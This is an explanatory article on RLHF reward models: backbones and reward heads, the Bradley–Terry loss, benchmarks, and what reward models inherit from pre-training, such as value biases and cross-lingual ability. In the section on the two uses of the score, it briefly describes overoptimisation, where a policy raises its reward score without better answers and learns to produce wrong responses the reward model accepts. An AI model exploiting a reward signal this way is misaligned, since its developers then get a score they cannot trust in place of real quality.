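# What reward models inherit from pre-training, and which errors they catch and miss

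## How a reward model is built from a language model

A reward model takes a prompt and one response, and usually returns a single number that is higher for better responses. Developers use these scores to train another language model, or to choose among its outputs. Reward models are useful for tasks such as writing a clear explanation or a tactful letter, where nobody can write down a rule for what counts as good in the way a unit test does for a program. Instead, people (or, increasingly, other language models) compare responses, and the reward model learns to predict which one they would prefer. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and most people first saw its results in ChatGPT.

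Nearly all reward models begin as a language model, called the backbone, that has already been trained on a very large body of text. When a reward model gives a false statement a low score, the cause may lie in the preference data or in something the backbone had already learned. Inherited judgement is the part of the scoring that comes from the backbone. Its extent matters most when a response contains an error. An obvious error, such as a self-contradiction, nonsense, or an answer to another question, is visible on the surface of the response. A subtle error occurs in a fluent and coherent response, and finding it requires knowing a fact or checking a step.

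### From next-token prediction to a score

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pre-training it assigns a score to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one, at each position in a passage. The passage itself supplies the right answer, so the training procedure can adjust the model's parameters a little to shrink the discrepancy, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes this loop as running over billions of steps. Nothing in the objective rewards truth or helpfulness as such. Still, predicting the word after "The capital of France is" goes better with some trace of geography in the parameters, and predicting the last line of a derivation goes better with some trace of algebra. (On a web full of mistakes, it also goes better with some trace of the common mistakes.)

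A model that has only been pre-trained continues text and does not reliably answer questions. If a prompt asks for the capital of France, the model may continue by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). Instruction tuning fixes this by training the model on example conversations, with the same next-token loss applied only to the tokens of the response. It needs little data compared with pre-training. For the chat models in *Llama 2* (2023), Meta stopped collecting its own examples at 27,540.

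Either sort of model can serve as a backbone. Internally, a language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, the hidden state, and its last layer converts that state into one score per vocabulary token. To make a reward model, developers remove the last layer and put a reward head in its place, a small layer, usually linear, that turns the hidden state into one number:

$$r(x, y) = w \cdot h(x, y) + b$$

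Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and h is the hidden state at the response's final token. The final token is the natural place to read the reward because the model processes text from left to right and has processed the whole response only at that point. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) notes that the standard recipe discards the outputs at all earlier tokens.

The head is much smaller than the backbone. Llama-3.2-1B has a hidden state of 2,048 numbers, so a linear head on it has 2,048 weights and a bias, while the backbone has roughly a billion parameters. The head's weights start out random, as they do in *CRISP* (2026), which builds reward models on two small Qwen3 backbones. Before training, the score is therefore an arbitrary projection of whatever the backbone represents. *CRISP* trains the backbone and head together, which is the usual choice. *OR Else* (2026)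 freezes the backbone and trains only a larger head, with about a million parameters, so the score can only use distinctions that were already in the hidden states.

The choice of backbone also determines what knowledge is available to the reward model. Meta started its reward models from checkpoints of the chat model so that both would have the same knowledge. It reasoned that a mismatch could lead the reward model to favour hallucinations, which are fluent statements with no basis in fact. But the backbone can be much weaker than the model whose answers it scores. For InstructGPT, an early RLHF system described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI used 6-billion-parameter reward models throughout, even for a 175-billion-parameter language model, partly to save compute and partly because training a reward model at the larger size could be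 unstable.

### The Bradley–Terry loss

The training data consists of preference pairs: two responses to one prompt, with a label saying which is better. The usual loss comes from a model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each item has a hidden strength p > 0, and a judge prefers item i to item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as e^r, where r can take any value, turns this into σ(r_i − r_j), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Fitting the scores to the observed labels by maximum likelihood then gives the loss for one pair, where y_c is the chosen response and y_r the rejected one:

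$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

Suppose the chosen response scores 1.5 and the rejected one −0.5. The difference is 2, and σ(2) ≈ 0.88, so the model predicts an 88% chance that a labeller prefers the chosen response. The loss is −log 0.88, about 0.13. If the two scores were equal, the prediction would be 50% and the loss log 2, about 0.69. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be about 2.13, and its gradient with respect to the scores would be about seven times as large as in the first case.

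Scores of 101.5 and 99.5 would have given the same prediction and the same loss. Only the difference between scores matters, so the zero point is arbitrary. OpenAI shifted its scores so that responses written by its labellers averaged zero. The loss only compares responses to the same prompt, so the offset can also vary from prompt to prompt without changing the loss. A score of 1.5 therefore ranks a response against others to the same prompt, but it doesn't show that the response is correct, because the higher-scoring of two responses may only be the less bad of two wrong answers.

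In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) show that the size of the update one pair makes to the head is proportional to the distance between the hidden states of the two responses. If the backbone represents a correct answer and a subtly wrong one almost identically, the pair barely changes the head, however clear the label. A trainable backbone can learn to represent the two differently, and most of the change seems to happen there. Hong and colleagues found that the length of the head's weight vector stayed near its starting value of 1, while the hidden states of chosen and rejected responses moved apart over training.

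Researchers have proposed many refinements of the loss, such as a margin that requires a wider gap between the two scores when the labeller's preference was strong, but none has become standard. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used the unmodified loss and reported leading results among open reward models on seven benchmarks, which they attributed to the data.

### Scalar, generative and implicit reward models

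A scalar reward model has a reward head that outputs a number directly, without written reasoning. Much of the literature calls this type "discriminative". *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) also describes two other types.

A generative reward model keeps the next-token output layer and writes its judgement as text, often after some reasoning, and developers extract the score from that text. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) also counts as generative any model whose score comes from token probabilities. The simplest generative reward model is an ordinary language model prompted to say which of two responses is better. A language model that works as the base for a scalar reward model may not work for a generative one. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) built scalar reward models from an instruction-tuned Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters,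 failed to build a generative one from the same model, and switched to a 49-billion-parameter model already trained to reason.

An implicit reward model has no head and writes no verdict. It arises from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, give the reward that such training implies:

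$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The fraction divides the probability that the trained model π gives the response by the probability that a reference model gives it. The reference is normally the same model before DPO, so a response scores high if training made it more likely. The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) classifies implicit reward models as discriminative because they too output only a number.

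Researchers working on mathematics use two related kinds of model, which differ more in their labels than in their architecture. An outcome reward model learns from solutions marked right or wrong and predicts whether the final answer is correct, while a process reward model grades each step of the solution.

### Two uses of the score

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. The policy writes a response y to a prompt x, the reward model gives it a score r(x, y), and an optimiser adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. This cycle repeats with new responses. Developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point, so the policy is trained to maximise r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], where π is the policy, π_ref is the policy before reinforcement learning, and β sets the strength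 of the penalty. The penalty is meant to limit overoptimisation, in which the score keeps rising but the quality of the responses does not.

In best-of-N sampling, the policy generates N responses to one prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the policy, but developers can also fine-tune it on the highest-scoring responses, a method known as rejection sampling. Meta used only rejection sampling for the earlier versions of its Llama 2 chat models and later added reinforcement learning on top.

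Best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning are both vulnerable to false positives, which are wrong responses that the reward model accepts or scores above correct ones. In best-of-N sampling, a single false positive with the highest score is returned as the answer to that prompt. In reinforcement learning, rewarding false positives trains the policy to produce more responses like them.

### Pairwise accuracy

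The standard measure of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the better response gets the higher score. Random guessing gives 50%. RewardBench, a benchmark introduced by Lambert and colleagues, contains 2,985 human-verified pairs. In many of them, the rejected response has a specific flaw, such as a bug or a false fact.

A reward model's accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how the test set was labelled. On older test sets of raw human preferences, the practical ceiling is between 60 and 70% because annotators disagree with one another. OpenAI's labellers for InstructGPT agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and its reward models predicted the choices of labellers in their training data with 72.4% accuracy (69.6% for labellers outside it). That is about as high as such a test allows. On pairs with a verified answer, 72% accuracy would mean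 that the model scored the wrong response higher in more than a quarter of pairs.

Accuracy also depends heavily on how much the two responses differ in quality. Meta's helpfulness reward model reached 80.7% on helpfulness pairs that annotators had marked "significantly better", but only 54.7%, not much above chance, on those they had marked "negligibly better" or unsure. Some of that drop is noise in the labels, since people disagree more about close calls. A single average hides this spread, and a higher average on one benchmark doesn't reliably mean better results on another. Liu and colleagues found that as reward models climbed from about 80 to above 90 on RewardBench, their results on other benchmarks sometimes rose, sometimes fell and sometimes stayed the same.

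### How much data each stage has

Preference datasets range from thousands of pairs to tens of millions. *OR Else* used 8,000 pairs. OpenAI had 33,000 prompts for InstructGPT's reward model, each with four to nine ranked responses, or roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs. Meta collected 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 and listed 2.9 million in total, including public datasets. Liu and colleagues trained on 26 million pairs filtered from 40 million.

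Meta's 2.9 million comparisons contain about 3.5 billion tokens, with two responses per comparison and an average of 596 tokens for each prompt and response together. Pre-training corpora for models of this kind contain trillions of tokens, and 3.5 billion is about a third of one per cent of even one trillion. At the same average length, the collection of Liu and colleagues would be perhaps 3% of one trillion, but language models and earlier reward models did most of its labelling and filtering, so a reward model trained on it partly learns the judgements of language models.

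The gap between pre-training and preference data is, if anything, larger than token counts suggest, because pre-training has a target at every token, whereas a preference pair supplies only one binary label. It is hard to see how 2.9 million such labels could give a reward model a working knowledge of chemistry or case law. If the model penalises a wrong boiling point, the information needed to detect the error most likely came from the backbone's pre-training.

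That is a reason to expect inheritance, but it is far from proof. A small dataset can change how a large model behaves, as the 27,540 examples behind Llama 2's chat behaviour show. Preference training could just as well teach the reward model to rely on shortcuts, which are features such as length or formatting that predict the labels without making a response better. The knowledge may be in the backbone without affecting the score.

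### The argument in four premises

The case for relying on inherited judgement to catch errors needs all four of the following to hold.

1. The backbone can tell good responses from bad ones. The evidence here comes from testing the backbone before any preference training: asking it for verdicts, comparing the probabilities it gives to right and wrong answers, or fitting a simple classifier to its hidden states. An error that none of these methods can find in the backbone is not one that the reward model could inherit the ability to catch.

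2. Preference training gives the score access to that ability. Experiments can hold the preference data fixed and swap the backbone, as Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, did with 40 chat models, or freeze the backbone and train only the head. Cases in which the backbone identifies an error when asked, and the reward model built on it scores the response highly anyway, count against the premise.

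3. The ability carries over to new cases. This calls for test pairs unlike the training pairs. Hong and colleagues separate new prompts from responses by models absent from the training data, and also test the two together; OpenAI's held-out labellers probe a milder change, in whose preferences the model has to predict.

4. It survives optimisation. A reward model can rank a fixed set of responses well and still fail once a policy trains against its score, so the evidence has to come from policies after such training, with a separate measure of quality. Hong and colleagues use another reward model as that measure. This makes the experiment affordable, though any error that both reward models miss goes uncounted.

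## What a reward model takes over from pre-training

The volume of pre-training makes inheritance likely, but to show that it happens, researchers need to separate the backbone's effect on a score from the effect of the preference data. They can change the backbone while keeping the preference data fixed, change the data while keeping the backbone fixed, or score cases that the data never covered.

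### Three tests of inheritance

If two reward models are trained on the same preference pairs with the same settings but start from different backbones, any difference in how they score an answer comes from the backbones or from chance. The head's starting weights and the order of the pairs vary from run to run, so a careful comparison repeats each run several times. It is harder to tell which property of the backbone is responsible, because two backbones usually differ in many ways at once, including size, vocabulary, pre-training text and instruction tuning.

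Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, removed nearly all of these differences. They pre-trained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Within a size, the five differed only in the random seed, which set the starting parameters and the sample of text from a single web corpus. They then trained five reward models from each language model on the same preference data, for a total of 25 per task and size. The 25 had similar accuracy on held-out pairs like the training pairs. At the largest size, their accuracy on summaries of Reddit posts averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models with different pre-training seeds each picked the best of 16 new responses to a prompt, they picked different ones more than half the time. The response a reward model picked also got higher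 ratings from other reward models that shared its pre-training run than from those that didn't.

These backbones had presumably learned much the same things, so a difference in knowledge probably isn't the main cause. Eisenstein and colleagues describe the problem as underspecification. Many scoring functions fit the preference pairs about equally well, and the backbone influences which one training produces.

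However, swapping the backbone reveals only differences between reward models. If every large language model has absorbed the same misconception from the web, the reward models built on them may all share it, and their scores will agree. The test therefore gives a lower bound on how much reward models inherit from pre-training. It also can't show which of two scores is right unless the test pairs have verified answers. Comparisons of accuracy, such as the one by Ahrabian and colleagues, address that question.

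Researchers can also keep the backbone and change the preference data. A pattern in the scores that remains after the change probably comes from the backbone, and varying the number of preference pairs shows how much data it takes to remove it. However, preference datasets resemble one another, which weakens the test. If the labellers behind two datasets both favour long answers, a reward model trained on either will too, whatever its backbone. The test is more convincing when researchers also swap the backbone and find the same difference between backbones with each dataset.

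The most direct evidence that a reward model takes an ability from pre-training comes from cases its preference data never covered. If no preference pair contains Korean and the model still ranks Korean answers correctly, it can't have learned to read Korean from the pairs. But it may have learned a shortcut from them, such as "longer is better", that it can apply in any language. A good score on new cases therefore needs to be compared with the score from ranking by length alone.

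### Word preferences in ten open reward models

A reward model can score any text as a response, even a single token. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) submitted every token in a reward model's vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and ranked the tokens by score. This takes about 128,000 scores for a reward model built on Llama 3, Meta's family of open language models, and about 256,000 for one built on Google's Gemma 2. Because the ranking includes every token, researchers don't have to guess in advance which answers might be interesting.

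One developer released two reward models trained on the same preference data, one built on Gemma and the other on Llama. The Gemma-based model gave its highest score to "LOVE" and the Llama-based one to "freedom". Across ten leading open reward models, the backbone alone accounted for about 27% of the variation in how similarly they ranked tokens. But when the regression also included the models' RewardBench rankings, the effect of the backbone was only marginally significant (p < .10).

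Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, returned to the same ten reward models, four built on Gemma 2 and six on Llama 3. They wrote 54 variants of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. Each score takes a separate pass through the model, so with more prompts they scored only words from two dictionaries that psychologists had compiled and validated. One, the "Big Two" dictionary, lists words for agency, meaning the pursuit of individual goals (freedom, success, ability), and for communion, meaning relationships with other people (love, family, friendship).

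For prompts about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. For prompts about the worst thing, both differences reversed. One would expect this reversal if the scores reflect something like a value, and not just a higher score for certain words whatever the question. The effect was moderate, with a Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation) of 0.40–0.43. If the ranks followed a normal distribution, a random draw from the higher group would be higher than a random draw from the lower one about 61% of the time.

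The split is also relative, because communion tokens outnumbered agency tokens in both families when Christian and colleagues looked at the ten highest-scoring tokens in the full vocabulary. The Gemma-based models had on average five communion tokens and no agency tokens, and the Llama-based models had 3.67 and 2.33.

The other dictionary covers five moral foundations, and its results were less clear. When prompts asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked words for authority and fairness higher than the Gemma-based models did, while the Gemma-based models ranked words for care, loyalty and sanctity higher. But the differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity went the same way when prompts asked for the worst thing, so they can hardly reflect a view about those foundations.

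Comparing these ten reward models isn't enough to establish the cause, because their developers used different preference data and most of the Gemma-based models are larger than the Llama-based ones. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion.

If the split comes from the backbones, it should be there before any reward training. To test this, Christian and colleagues ranked 82 agency and communion nouns by the probability that each of two small language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, gave them as an answer to the prompt. The same split, including the reversal for the worst thing, appeared in both the instruction-tuned and the purely pre-trained versions.

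They then compared the two language models across the whole vocabulary. The log-ratio behind implicit reward models can compare any two language models. On its own it is dominated by junk. A token with a probability of one in a billion under one model and one in a quadrillion under the other has a log-ratio of nearly 14, although neither model would ever produce it. So Christian and colleagues weighted the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

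$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + q)(\log q - \log p)$$

Here p is the token's probability under Gemma and q is its probability under Llama. The junk token now scores almost zero, while a token with probabilities of 5% and 50% scores about 0.63. To check the measure, they fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words related to authority. When they compared the copy with the original, those words were the top ten tokens.

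When Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B were compared on this measure, "Freedom" was at the Llama end of the vocabulary and "Love" was at the Gemma end, behind only a pair of asterisks used for formatting. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap tended to grow with size. Differences in size between the compared models therefore probably don't explain the result, at least for the backbones.

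### How much preference data it takes to remove the difference

To rule out differences in the preference data, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with identical settings and the Bradley–Terry loss. Some runs used about 77,000 pairs from the Skywork dataset, and the others used between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from the Unified Feedback dataset. The researchers saved each model every 1,000 steps and repeated the token search on the saved copies.

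In the Skywork runs, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed over the first four saved copies, and levelled off about a third of the way through training, but it had not closed by the end. The preference data seems to have pulled both models towards similar rankings, judging by the words whose ranks changed most. In the Gemma-based model, "choice" rose while "neighbors" and "volunteers" fell, and in the Llama-based model, "families" and "marriages" rose while "decision" fell.

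The final gap depended little on the source of the pairs but did depend on their number, and mitigating it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Each run went through its data twice, so runs with more pairs also had more training steps. The extra steps alone probably don't explain the result, because the Skywork gap stopped narrowing less than halfway through training. The 100,000 figure is not a general threshold, since two reward models from another group, which keep the language head and add a regulariser, still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs.

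Results from a third backbone fit less well with the idea that preference data gradually removes the backbone's influence. In an exploratory extension, Christian and colleagues trained reward models on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. These ranked communion words even further above agency words than the Gemma-based models did. The difference didn't shrink during the Skywork run, may have widened, and was still there after 106,000 pairs. So the backbone may affect what a reward model learns from its preference pairs as well as where it starts.

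Christian and colleagues cite concurrent work by Murthy and colleagues that gives the general pattern some independent support. In that work, on value trade-offs in language models, the gaps between base models were also largest at the start of training and narrowed without closing.

All of this evidence comes from very short answers. In the 2025 study, Christian and colleagues also searched for high-scoring responses of several tokens and found similar biases, but a nine-token response is still much shorter than a paragraph of explanation. The reward models in the controlled runs had only 2 or 3 billion parameters. The runs also used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the backbone's weights fixed and trains small added matrices, so full training might overwrite more of what the backbone learned in pre-training.

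The more serious limit for error detection is that the experiments measure values. "What is the greatest thing ever?" has no wrong answer. Preference datasets contain many pairs in which one answer is better because the other is wrong, but probably few that bear on love versus freedom. A difference between backbones could easily last longer where the data gives little signal than where it gives a clear one, so neither the size of this gap nor the figure of 100,000 pairs applies to errors.

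### Preferences learned in one language and applied in another

Tests across languages show more directly what a reward model takes over from pre-training, because each test pair has a better and a worse answer. In the simplest design, developers train a reward model only on English pairs and test it on Korean pairs.

To rank the Korean pairs by their content, the model must understand the answers and apply some standard of quality to them. The English pairs can teach the standard but not Korean, because they never show which Korean word means what. If the dataset is entirely English, it contains no Korean tokens, so training has no examples from which to adjust the numbers that represent them. The knowledge of Korean must come from the backbone. For the standard to carry over, the backbone must also represent a Korean answer and its English equivalent similarly enough that a score fitted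 to one works on the other.

In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on human ratings in one language and used it to improve a language model in another, by reinforcement learning or best-of-N sampling. The ratings covered summaries in six languages and dialogue in three. Human judges preferred the improved model to the original in up to about 70% of cases. Sometimes a reward model from another language did better than one trained in the target language. Wu and colleagues suspect that a reward model picks up shortcuts tied to particular words, and that a language model writing in a different language rarely produces those words and so can't exploit them.

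On held-out ratings, the transferred reward models often beat simple baselines, but only modestly, and on dialogue some did worse than a rule based on length alone. The reward models agreed with that rule on 72.6% of dialogue pairs, compared with the 56.6% expected from their accuracies. Wu and colleagues note that this doesn't mean the models rely only on length, and that people often disagree about these ratings too. Still, some of what transferred between languages may have been a shortcut.

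Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) made a more controlled comparison in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*. They assembled 86,000 English preference pairs, machine-translated them into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese, and trained a separate reward model on each version. They then tested the models on translations of RewardBench. The table gives pairwise accuracy in per cent for the models built on Llama 3.2 3B. The first figure in each cell is for the model trained on English pairs, and the second is for the model trained on pairs in the test language.

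| Test language | Overall | Chat | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 79.3 / 75.0 | 86.3 / 79.1 | 72.4 / 65.5 |
| Italian | 79.0 / 73.0 | 83.0 / 75.4 | 75.1 / 65.7 |
| Korean | 71.6 / 67.3 | 69.8 / 69.6 | 73.0 / 60.1 |
| Chinese | 70.2 / 65.6 | 54.7 / 68.7 | 79.3 / 52.6 |

English pairs gave the higher overall accuracy in all four languages, and also on a Qwen backbone. Hong and colleagues attribute this to how training changes the backbone's hidden states. They fed each reward model the same passage in five languages and measured how similar the resulting states were. Training on English kept the states closest to those of the original backbone, while training on Korean made them most similar across languages. On this account, English pairs work best because they best preserve the distinctions the backbone already had.

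Translation errors are a competing explanation. The non-English models were trained on machine-translated pairs, and a mistranslated line of code or calculation can make a right answer wrong. The reasoning scores suggest that this matters, since the model trained on 86,000 Chinese pairs scored 52.6% on Chinese reasoning pairs, barely above chance.

The reasoning tests also measure language ability less than they seem to. Many of them concern programs in languages such as Python, Java and Rust, and a Python function looks much the same whether the request above it is in English or Chinese. The English-trained model even did better on Chinese reasoning than on Spanish. In ordinary Chinese conversation, where understanding Chinese matters more, it scored only 54.7%, 14 points below the model trained on Chinese pairs. The results for Spanish and Italian chat, 86.3% and 83.0%, are better evidence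 of inherited ability. For the four-premise argument, they suggest that preference training can let the score draw on knowledge in the backbone, and that the result carries over to cases outside the preference data.

How far this ability carries over depends partly on the language. Developers train reward models mostly on English preferences. *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) tested 25 models of all three types on a translation of RewardBench into 23 languages. Accuracy was generally higher in languages with more text available for training, and the average across models ranged from 62.8% in Arabic to 68.7% in Portuguese. One would expect this pattern if the ability comes from pre-training, but machine translation may also be worse for languages with less text, which would make those test pairs harder for any model.

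The type of reward model also mattered. Generative reward models lost an average of 3% in other languages compared with English, while scalar and implicit ones lost more than 8%. One scalar model, built on Llama 3.1 8B, lost 20.8 points on chat. Its accuracy was 79.8% in Spanish and 64.0% in Hebrew. Gemma 2 9B, an ordinary language model used as a generative judge, scored 77.6% and 75.0%. The two models have different backbones, so the comparison isn't clean, but it shows that a language model of about that size can judge Hebrew nearly as well as Spanish. Scalar scoring may therefore leave some of a backbone's ability unused.

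Later work has found mixed results on transfer between languages. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) used preferences learned in English to reward responses in Bengali, Swahili and Thai, and reported gains in all three over successive rounds of training. *Relic* (2025) found that reward models trained on languages with plenty of data were often unreliable on Indian languages with little data. *CroCo* (2026) reports that Skywork-Reward-V2, a newer reward model with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 backbone, outperforms the earlier models on the multilingual benchmark. Its backbone and preference data are both newer, so the improvement could come from either.

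### Inherited abilities and inherited biases

A reward model can transfer successfully to a new language and still miss errors in answers written in that language. Son, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, found that skill at evaluating English answers carried over readily to Korean, and often mattered more than proficiency in Korean. But the same evaluators failed to penalise factual mistakes and misrepresentations of Korean culture.

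A reward model inherits both abilities and biases from its pre-trained backbone, because preference training doesn't treat them differently. Either can remain as long as it doesn't cause wrong rankings on the training pairs. For example, the model can keep the backbone's knowledge of Spanish and its tendency to rank "freedom" above "love".

Reward models may also inherit a bias toward common words. Christian and colleagues (2025) found that words that are more common in English tended to get higher scores. The relationship was statistically significant in all ten reward models for a prompt about the best thing and in seven for a prompt about the worst. After an adjustment for the tendency of common words to be positive, it was significant in two models for the first prompt and eight for the second. Christian and colleagues tentatively suggest that the bias is leakage from next-token prediction,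 which gives common words high probabilities. Single-word tests can't show whether something similar happens with whole statements, but if it does, it would give a familiar misconception an advantage over an unfamiliar fact.

A larger backbone usually contains more knowledge, but it isn't necessarily less biased. The gap between "Freedom" and "Love" tended to grow with the size of the language models. More preference data can reduce a bias, as it did for the Gemma- and Llama-based reward models, but it may damage abilities at the same time. If Hong and colleagues are right about hidden states, their training on Korean pairs did such damage.

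Reward models can also agree on a judgement that is wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues give the example of a long-winded reply that failed to answer the user's question but that every reward model in a group scored as good. Those models shared preference data as well as pre-training text, so the mistake could have come from either.

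## How pre-trained knowledge reaches the reward score

A reward model can give a wrong answer a high score even when its backbone represents the error. In a scalar reward model, pre-trained knowledge affects the score only through the reward head, so the score reflects that knowledge only if preference training makes the head respond to it.

### The reward head reads one direction

Without the constant b, which doesn't affect rankings, the score is r(x, y) = w · h(x, y). The hidden state h has thousands of dimensions, but the score depends only on its component along a single direction, w. Two responses whose hidden states differ only at right angles to w therefore get the same score. If the backbone encodes accuracy along some direction, the score reflects accuracy only to the extent that w points that way too.

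Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, derived what a single training step does when the backbone is frozen and only the head learns. A step on one preference pair changes the score of any other response y′ to a prompt x′ by

$$\Delta r(x', y') = \eta\, g\; h(x', y') \cdot \big[h(x, y_c) - h(x, y_r)\big]$$

Here η is the learning rate and g = σ(r(x, y_r) − r(x, y_c)), a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks as the model scores the chosen response further above the rejected one. The other response's score rises if its hidden state aligns better with the chosen response's hidden state than with the rejected one's. Its wording affects this change only through the hidden state, so English pairs can train the head to rank Korean answers if the backbone represents the two languages similarly.

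If some head can rank every training pair correctly and training runs long enough, the direction of w converges to that of the shortest vector that separates all the pairs by a fixed margin. A reward model trained this way can miss subtle errors that its backbone represents. Suppose that in every training pair the chosen response is both more accurate and more thorough, and that the backbone represents the difference in thoroughness as 2 units along one axis and the difference in accuracy as 0.1 units along another. The shortest separating vector then gives thoroughness 20 times the weight of accuracy, so thoroughness contributes 400 times as much to the gap in scores. This reward model would score a thorough answer with a mistake higher than a brief answer without one. Training would force the head to rely on accuracy only if it included pairs in which the more accurate answer was less thorough.

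### Correctness in the hidden states

Some evidence suggests that hidden states contain a usable signal of correctness. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025) describes a test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's solutions to problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH. The researchers averaged the hidden states over all tokens of a solution, compressed the average to 50 numbers, and fitted a linear classifier to predict whether the solution was right. The classifier was about 80% accurate at every layer.

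The classifier was trained on labels of right and wrong, so the result shows what a linear head could extract, but preference training may still teach the head to extract something else. The 80% accuracy may also overstate how useful this information is for ranking. A classifier applied to solutions to many problems can do well partly by recognising hard problems, on which most solutions are wrong. That doesn't help a reward model compare two answers to the same problem. The similar accuracy at every layer is consistent with this concern, because the earliest layers have done little of the processing that checking a solution seems to require.

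### How preference training can distort features

Developers usually train the backbone along with the head, which lets the backbone learn features that help the score but can distort the pre-trained ones. For a single pair, the Bradley–Terry loss pushes the hidden state of the chosen response in the direction of the head's weight vector, w, and that of the rejected response in the opposite direction. Because w starts out random, the first updates rearrange the backbone's features along a direction unrelated to what it learned in pre-training. The loss still falls because the backbone adapts to the head. Consistent with this, Hong and colleagues found that w kept nearly the same length while the hidden states of chosen and rejected responses moved apart.

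The harm shows up mainly on inputs unlike the training data. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, took the idea from Kumar and colleagues, who in 2022 demonstrated the effect of a random head in theory and on a range of image tasks. Yang and colleagues proposed a remedy for reward models, which is to keep the language head next to the new reward head. Both heads read the same hidden states, and the loss combines their two objectives:

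$$L = (1 - \alpha)\,L_{\text{reward}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{text}}$$

In the simplest version, the text loss falls when the language head gives a higher probability to the chosen response. The loss stays low only if the hidden states retain the information needed to predict text. The weight α is small, 0.01 by default. Two other versions used DPO for the text loss, but the simplest one gave the most stable results.

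The table shows pairwise accuracy in per cent for reward models built on an instruction-tuned Gemma with 2 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues trained them on samples of the Unified-Feedback dataset and tested them on held-out pairs from the same source and on two outside test sets. In the frozen version, they trained only a small nonlinear head.

| Training pairs | Method | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
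|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Frozen backbone | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| 8,000 | Ordinary training | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| 8,000 | With text loss | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.8 |
| 40,000 | Frozen backbone | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| 40,000 | Ordinary training | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | With text loss | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| 400,000 | Frozen backbone | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| 400,000 | Ordinary training | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
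| 400,000 | With text loss | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

With 8,000 pairs, ordinary training did better than training with a frozen backbone on familiar data but worse on HHH-Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. This is the pattern expected from distortion. But the two performed equally well on MT-Bench, so only one test set gives direct evidence of harm. With more data, ordinary training did better on every test set.

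With 400,000 training pairs, the text loss added 1.1 points on Unified-Feedback, which matches the training distribution, and 6.4 on HHH-Alignment, which doesn't. Part of that gain could come from extra practice on good responses rather than from preserving features. To test this, Yang and colleagues computed the text loss on general text from the web, books and scientific papers, which doesn't show which answers people prefer. With 400,000 pairs, this worked about as well as using the chosen responses. With 40,000 it helped less, but the model still scored 74.5% on HHH-Alignment, compared with 70.3% for ordinary training. So preserving general features probably accounts for much of the gain.

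Adding the text loss helped with some kinds of comparison more than others. For a 7-billion-parameter Mistral backbone trained on 40,000 pairs, adding it (with a linear head) raised accuracy on the reasoning part of RewardBench from 57.9% to 82.5%. On Chat-Hard, RewardBench's set of difficult conversational pairs, accuracy rose only from 50.7% to 52.4%, still close to chance.

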